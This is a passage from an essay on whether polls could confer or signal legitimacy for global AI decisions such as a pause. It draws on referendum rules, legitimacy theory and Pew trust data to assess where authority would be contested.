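A majority can lose under rules that people know in advance. In 1979, 51.6% of voters in Scotland supported a Scottish assembly, but Parliament had required the support of 40% of everyone entitled to vote, and the "yes" side reached 33%. In Switzerland, constitutional amendments need a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. A 2020 proposal to make Swiss companies liable for harm they cause abroad won 50.7% of the vote but failed because most cantons opposed it. A world vote on AI would need a similar rule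 about whether to count people, countries or both.

Referendums also face the boundary problem. Valentini treats the 2016 Brexit referendum as a case in which some people who should have had a say did not get one. Most citizens of other EU countries living in Britain couldn't vote, nor could Britons who had lived abroad for more than 15 years. Parliament had the legal power to decide who could vote, so an unfair choice would not have made the referendum legally meaningless. A pollster has no power to decide who belongs to a global electorate.

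A global poll could authorize someone only if, before anyone answered, there was an agreed procedure for who may take part and how large a majority is needed, and people knew that the result would bind them. Someone would also have to be named in advance to carry out the result, with limits on what they could do and a way to remove them and reverse the decision.

A decision might have authority without everyone being asked, if the law provided for it. Twelve jurors can send a person to prison because the law gives their verdict that effect, but a poll could not, even if millions of respondents called the person guilty. A world assembly chosen by lot, or Gallup's "sampling referendum", could in principle have authority on the same basis as a jury.

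A majority in a poll could have authority only if somebody had first agreed to the procedure. A second poll, asking whether people would accept the first as binding, would need a third to make it binding, and so on. Countries avoid this regress because they already have constitutions and courts. The closest equivalent at world level is a treaty, and states have occasionally used one to accept majority rule in advance. Amendments to the United Nations Charter, for example, bind every member once two-thirds of them have ratified, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Governments could write a treaty that gave a world vote on AI legal force. The vote's authority would then come from the treaty, which would not have much effect unless the states with the most advanced AI joined.

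### Polls as evidence for a claim to represent people

Without such an arrangement, a poll can still support a more modest claim. The political theorist Michael Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2010) examines cases of people who claim to represent others without having been elected. One example is the singer Bono, who said that he represented many people in Africa who had no voice, and admitted that they hadn't asked him to. Saward treats representation as a claim that someone makes to an audience and that the people concerned can accept or reject. Evidence can help show whether such a claim is reasonable or absurd.

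Anthony Aguirre, FLI's director, told an audience that included governments and the press that FLI had asked humanity about superintelligence. Its survey covered only Americans, so it was poor evidence of what humanity thinks. A perfect global poll that found a majority for a pause would have been excellent evidence. FLI could then have told any government that most people wanted a pause, and a government that denied it would have been wrong.

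A perfect poll could show that most people want a pause in AI development, but it would be much weaker evidence that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) represents them. Someone may want a pause but dislike the campaigners calling for it, or prefer to let her own government speak for her. A pollster could ask whether people accept FLI as their spokesman. If most said yes, FLI's claim to speak for them would be more credible, but it would still have no right to close a laboratory.

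## Polls as a sign of where authority would be contested

A poll that can't authorize a decision may still help predict who will refuse to accept it. Suppose a council plans to close a bridge to cars, and two-thirds of the people on the north bank tell a pollster that the council has no right to decide this. The poll doesn't change the council's legal powers, but the council should expect lawsuits and blocked roads from them. *Contestation* is open refusal by affected people or states to accept that a decision-maker had the right to decide.

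Polls can be evidence of sociological legitimacy, meaning whether people accept an authority as rightful. Using a poll to show where authority would be contested is a weaker claim than a global mandate and easier to support, since a survey of one population is enough to find opposition there. The pollster still has to reach the right people, ask a fair question and find out whether respondents hold a settled view.

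### Why people accept international institutions

In *The social legitimacy of international organisations* (2014), the political scientists Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg tested three explanations for why people do or don't have confidence in the United Nations: that they feel it represents their interests, that they think it performs well, or that they extend to it whatever confidence they have in political institutions at home. The evidence supported the second and third but gave little support to the first. If an AI agency works the same way, giving every region a fair share of seats might not win over people who already distrust their own parliament.

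Stockholm University's *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations* describes an experiment on the same subject with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. The results, reported in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, were more encouraging for reformers, since both fair procedures and good performance raised people's opinion of an organization. But these effects were weakest for climate bodies, where trust depended on people's political beliefs rather than on how the institution was run. The same could happen with AI bodies if parties divide over AI.

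Officials may also misjudge how much the public accepts their authority. Dellmuth and colleagues compared citizens' confidence in six international organizations, including the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization, with that of political and other elites, and found that elites generally had more. Diplomats who negotiate an AI treaty could therefore overestimate how readily their publics will accept it, which is a good reason to run a poll before signing.

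### Opposition counts for more than support

A majority against a decision-maker tends to be stronger evidence than a majority in favour. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people accept a new AI agency's right to decide. If they do, there is a 90% chance that a poll will find a majority for the agency's latest decision. If they don't, the chance is still 60%, because people often like a decision made by someone they would not have chosen. A majority in favour then raises the probability that people accept the agency from 50% to 60% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)), while a majority against lowers it to 20% (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4)).

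The asymmetry depends on those invented numbers, however, and can disappear. Most people accept that a tax office may collect taxes, and most would rather pay less. If a majority against a tax rise is equally likely whether or not people accept the office's right to collect, the poll is not evidence of whether they accept it. Pollsters who want to predict where authority would be contested should therefore ask respondents who has the right to decide, as well as whether they like the decision.

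Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, give a reason for a similar asymmetry in normative legitimacy, the actual right to rule. They propose a strong presumption that an international institution is illegitimate unless it has the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. Such consent is not enough on its own. A weak state may join because staying out would do it too much harm, officials make many decisions that no voter approved, and people in undemocratic states have no part in the consent. The institution must also avoid persistent violations of basic human rights, provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and follow its own rules. It must give outsiders the information they need to check whether it meets these conditions and to challenge its goals.

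A poll is not state consent, but a democratic government may eventually withdraw from an institution that its voters strongly oppose. Public opposition can therefore be a sign that state consent, which is normally necessary for legitimacy, is about to fail. Public support is evidence only about consent, and doesn't show whether the other conditions for legitimacy are met. Buchanan and Keohane don't require a world majority, because they think no global public yet exists to form one.

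The decision to continue AI development also affects everyone, so it should face the same test as a new AI treaty. Otherwise, giving opposition more weight than approval would favour inaction, because every new treaty will have opponents and companies could carry on as before. In all six countries in the POLITICO poll, support for continuing AI development was lower than support for a pause. A company that cites the opponents of a pause would have to explain why the larger number who want one do not count against its own plans.

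### When opposition should carry little weight

Some opposition is weak evidence about whether an institution has the right to act. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of a democratic state that is waging an unjust war and opposes an institution set up to restrain such wars. Its opposition hardly discredits the institution. Likewise, a majority that persecutes a minority can't make the persecution acceptable by voting for it. If a country's AI project seriously endangered people elsewhere, its citizens' opposition to foreign inspectors would deserve little weight for the same reason. But governments disagree about which projects are dangerous, so an inspector can't dismiss opponents just by asserting the danger.

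Opposition can also rest on a mistake or on almost no information. In Bangladesh, only 4% of adults have heard or read a lot about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026). A poll showing that most Bangladeshis opposed licences for training frontier models would therefore be poor evidence that the licences were wrong. A detailed objection from a few hundred Bangladeshi garment workers to software that monitors them would be better evidence against that software, even though they are a tiny share of the population.

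Misinformed opposition still matters when predicting where authority would be contested. A false rumour that a vaccine causes infertility can keep people away from a clinic. A government should therefore ask separately whether objectors are right and whether they are likely to act.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

The best cross-national data on whose authority would be contested come from Pew Research Center. In spring 2025, Poushter and colleagues asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted the United States, China, the EU and their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the table, "trust" combines the answers "a lot" and "some", and "distrust" combines "not too much" and "none at all".

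| Regulator | Median trust | Countries where most people trust it | Countries where most people distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 16 | 1 |
| European Union | 53% | 13 | 1 |
| United States | 37% | 7 | 12 |
| China | 27% | 4 | 16 |

Majorities trusted the United States only in Hungary, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria and South Korea. Majorities trusted China in Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The EU did better abroad than either, but fell short of a majority in four of its members (France, Greece, Italy and Poland), as well as in the United States, Japan, India, Turkey, South Africa and all three Latin American countries surveyed. In eight of the 25 countries, including the United States, France, Japan and Brazil, no candidate, including the country's own government, had the trust of more than half the public.

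The last two columns show why a lack of majority trust shouldn't be read as opposition. In Japan, 43% of people trusted the EU to regulate AI, 21% distrusted it and 37% were unsure. In Australia, 82% distrusted China. Japanese people might be indifferent to an EU rule, while Australians would almost certainly be hostile to a Chinese one.

In 2026 Pew put the same questions to 13,696 adults in 12 other places, mostly middle-income countries. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports median trust to regulate AI of 43% for China, 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. People trusted China most in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. The United States came ahead of both others only in the Philippines. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported the results under the headline *China leads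 US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026). That is accurate for the 12 places, but 43% is short of a majority. The 2025 and 2026 surveys had no country in common, so they can't show whether China's position has improved.

People in half of the 12 places trusted their own country more than any of the three powers. Pew Research Center found that people's trust in their own country was highest in Pakistan and Bangladesh, at about eight in ten, and lowest in Chile, Colombia, Peru, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem, at around four in ten or fewer. Trust can be as uninformed as opposition. Hardly anyone in Bangladesh had heard much about AI, so most people there were probably expressing confidence in their country generally.

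Much the same seems to be true of trust in foreign powers. Among Peruvians, 57% of those with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable one. In Turkey in 2025, the equivalent figures for the United States were 57% and 12%. The Pew researcher Moira Fagan told Euronews Next that China's popularity in middle-income countries probably contributes to its high figures on AI, according to IOL's *IA vai roubar empregos?*. Trust that depends on a country's reputation can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, early in Pew's fieldwork. The Wire's *The World Has Lost Faith in Trump, India Remains Uncertain* reports that opinion of the United States then fell in eight countries as interviewing went on. Two of the eight, Sri Lanka and Thailand, were among the 12 countries where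 Pew asked about regulating AI.

These answers are also about competence. A Greek who thinks her government will regulate AI badly (73% of Greeks had little or no trust in it) may still accept its right to pass a law. A Nigerian who trusts the United States to regulate AI well may be outraged if it claims to regulate AI in Nigeria. None of these surveys asked directly about the right to decide, but Pew's question is a reasonable substitute because people are more likely to challenge a regulator they distrust.

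National figures can also hide the people most likely to organize. Most Germans trusted the EU to regulate AI, but Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that only 43% of supporters of Alternative for Germany, a right-wing populist party, did, compared with 78% of other Germans. A party with seats in parliament can contest an EU decision far more effectively than the same number of unorganized individuals.

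### One government racing ahead

Pew's 2025 data suggest that if the United States tried to build superintelligence as fast as possible and ignored objections from abroad, those objections would be most common in Canada, Australia, Mexico, Turkey and every EU country surveyed except Hungary. Most people in each of these countries distrusted the United States to regulate AI. General opinion of the United States has since become less favourable. Razdan (2026) reports in *New poll shows eroding global trust in Trump and America* that only 23% of people across 36 countries had confidence in Donald Trump to do the right thing in world affairs. Objections might be weaker in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya, where more than 60% trusted the United States to regulate AI in 2025.

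If China raced ahead instead, the likely objectors would include Americans, Australians, Japanese, South Koreans and most Europeans. But China has become more popular elsewhere. Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026) report this shift in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S*, and Mo and Yang (2026) summarize the figures in *New poll finds China viewed more favorably than U.S*. Across 20 countries surveyed every year since 2023, the median share with a favourable view of China rose from 32% to 46%, while the share for the United States fell from 58% to 36%. In Pakistan, 90% had a favourable view of China. These figures don't show that Pakistanis would welcome a Chinese race to superintelligence, but a Pakistani government that accepted one would probably face less protest than a Japanese government that did.

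A racing government might also face opposition at home. In February 2026, 67% of Americans distrusted their government to regulate AI, and nearly two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). The distrust is strongly partisan. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats are now more sceptical than Republicans, so a change of president could reverse the pattern again even if AI policy stayed the same.

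A president could still appeal to some public beliefs. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI and only 12% thought the United States was. Someone who believes the country is behind may accept risks to catch up. In the POLITICO poll, nearly half of Trump voters took that view.

The weakest step in these inferences is from distrust to objection. A French person can distrust the United States to regulate AI and still use American chatbots. In Pew's survey, 71% of French people distrusted the United States as a regulator. In Public First's 15-country survey, only 19% of people outside the United States said they did not trust an American AI model, according to The Next Web. The two surveys cover different populations, but the gap suggests that many people who dislike American leadership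 on AI would not boycott American AI products. Pew also has no figures for how the Chinese public would regard a race by its own government, or for any low-income country.

### A pause agreed by Western states

If the United States, Canada, Britain and the EU agreed to pause the training of more powerful AI systems, around half of adults in the six Western countries that POLITICO surveyed would welcome it. But between 31% and 40% wanted development to continue, which is a large enough minority to win elections if it cared about the issue. Some of these people might also object to whoever was imposing the pause. Americans were almost evenly divided on whether the EU could regulate AI effectively (43% trusted it and 40% did not), and few French people trusted the United States, so both sides could distrust a joint American and European body. No pollster seems to have asked about such a body.

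Whether people elsewhere had anything to contest would depend on the agreement's terms. If Western states paused only their own companies, they would claim no authority over Brazil or India, although people there might lose access to newer models. If the agreement also restricted chip sales or required inspections of foreign data centres, Western states would be deciding for people who had no part in it. Pew's figures suggest resistance in Latin America, where between 24% and 35% in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico trusted either the United States or the EU. In the FII Institute's 32-country survey, 77% wanted their country to build its own AI systems, which a chip embargo would obstruct.

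Governments of smaller states might sign anyway if refusing meant losing access to chips. Buchanan and Keohane argue that weak democracies have little choice but to join the World Trade Organization, and conclude that such consent does little to make an institution legitimate. A long list of signatories could therefore include many states whose publics objected.

We can't tell from the data how strong those objections would be. Pollsters have asked hardly anyone outside the six Western countries about a pause, and trust in a regulator is an imperfect guide to views on a particular rule. For example, a Mexican who distrusts the US government might still be relieved to see it restrain American companies.

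### A secret programme

A government might instead develop powerful AI in secret, as the United States developed the atomic bomb. Pollsters can't ask people whether they accept such a programme without revealing it. They could ask about an imaginary one, but people would have to guess its purpose, its dangers and who was in charge, all of which would affect their opinion of a real programme. Researchers can therefore only infer the public's reaction from other evidence.

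Some of that evidence suggests that people would object strongly to a secret AI programme. Majorities in all 11 countries studied by Sacchi and Buzzelli wanted an independent authority to monitor generative AI, and no authority can monitor a programme it doesn't know about. People also seem to care how an institution reaches its decisions. In *Communication about Procedure and Performance*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) tested this for seven international organizations in four countries and found that information about both an organization's procedures and its results affected whether people regarded it as legitimate. If people discovered that an AI programme had no outside oversight, that information about its procedures would be especially damaging to its legitimacy.

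Past polls taken after a secret programme was revealed are less one-sided. In August 1945, days after Americans learned that the atomic bomb existed, Gallup found that 85% approved of its use on Japanese cities. By then the programme had succeeded and the war was ending. After Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 that the US National Security Agency was collecting Americans' telephone records, 56% of respondents to a Pew and Washington Post poll considered the practice acceptable. By January 2014, after months of further revelations, Pew found that 40% approved of the agency's data collection and 53% disapproved. The questions differed, but the fall in approval suggests that the first poll after a secret comes out is a poor guide to opinion half a year later.

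These precedents also concern the public of the country that ran the programme. People in other countries would share the danger from a secret AI project without the national pride or the promised protection, so they would probably object more. Their governments might object first for the same reason, and a dispute between states could start without public opinion playing a part.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that secrecy itself creates a presumption of illegitimacy. They compare an institution that withholds information to someone who won't let a mechanic examine the used car they are selling, which entitles the buyer to assume that something is wrong. They allow exceptions, since negotiators who bargain in public may take rigid positions to impress people at home. A secret AI programme could claim an exception by arguing that publishing its methods would help rivals. That might justify hiding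 the methods, but it is harder to see how it would justify hiding the programme's existence, its budget and the names of its overseers.

### From an answer to an action

People who object in a poll may never do anything about it. If a share *o* of adults object to a decision, a share *m* of those care enough to act, and a share *a* of those have a practical way to do so, then the share who act is

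*o* × *m* × *a*.

If 60% of adults object to a decision (*o*), 10% of those care enough to act (*m*), and half of those are able to (*a*), then 3% of adults take part (0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5). In a country with 50 million adults, that is 1.5 million people, enough for an enormous protest but rarely enough to win an election. A poll usually measures only *o*. If a union or church takes up the cause, *m* and *a* can rise sharply while *o* stays the same, so two countries with identical poll results may react very differently to the same decision.

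Climate polls are the closest precedent, and they show larger majorities than polls on almost any specific AI policy. For the *Peoples' Climate Vote 2024*, which UNDP conducted with the University of Oxford, the polling company GeoPoll called randomly generated mobile phone numbers and interviewed more than 73,000 people in 77 countries. Eighty per cent wanted their country to strengthen its climate commitments, and 72% wanted it to replace fossil fuels quickly. Even in the United States and Russia, which were among the least enthusiastic large emitters, 66% wanted stronger commitments.

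*Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) used an even wider survey, in which Gallup put four questions to almost 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022 as part of its World Poll. Worldwide, 89% said their national government should do more to fight global warming, and 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to help. On average, respondents guessed that only 43% of people in their country would contribute.

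Organizations soon used both results to claim authority. UNDP had called its survey a vote, although respondents were not voting on anything, and its head, Achim Steiner, described the outcome as "loud and clear". In 2025 a group of news organizations started the 89 Percent Project, named after the finding by Andre and colleagues, to report on what it presented as a silent majority for climate action.

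Governments did much less than these majorities wanted. Fossil-fuel emissions of carbon dioxide reached a record in 2024, and the Global Carbon Project expected another in 2025. At the COP30 climate summit in Brazil in November 2025, governments agreed on a final text that did not mention fossil fuels by name. Americans elected Donald Trump less than five months after UNDP published its results, and in January 2025 he ordered the country's second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. Emissions might have been higher without public support for climate policy, and neither survey can show whether they would have been. But majorities of 80% and 89% did not force governments to act, and governments faced no general revolt when they failed to.

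The climate surveys were also a poor guide to where people would contest climate policy. In November 2018, French drivers began the yellow vest protests against a planned rise in fuel taxes, and within weeks the government had dropped it. In June 2021, 51.6% of Swiss voters rejected a law that would have raised charges on fuel and air tickets. Two years later, 59% accepted a law with a target of net zero emissions by 2050 and subsidies instead of new charges. A poll asking whether the government "should do more" would miss the difference between those two laws. Questions about who pays, and who decided that they should, would come closer to capturing it.

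Opinion on AI may be at a similar stage. Most Americans in the AP-NORC survey wanted their government to keep AI under human control, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI can't easily express a view on it by switching parties. The midterm elections are in November 2026, and so far there is little direct evidence that concern about AI has decided how people vote.

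Public opinion on AI may have influenced policy in two US cases, though each has other possible causes. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Polls had found the moratorium unpopular, but governors and state attorneys general of both parties had also campaigned against it. That November, voters in Georgia replaced two members of the commission that regulates the state's electricity prices, after a campaign about power bills in which data centres were an issue. The voters may have been worried about AI, but concern about power bills would also be a reason to object to other large users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters.

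Workers have gone further than voters in contesting how AI is used. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract that limits how studios can use it. They had a union, an employer to bargain with and a specific demand. Most people who tell pollsters that they fear losing control of AI have none of these, so a government that overrode their wishes might face little organized resistance at first, however large the majority in the poll.
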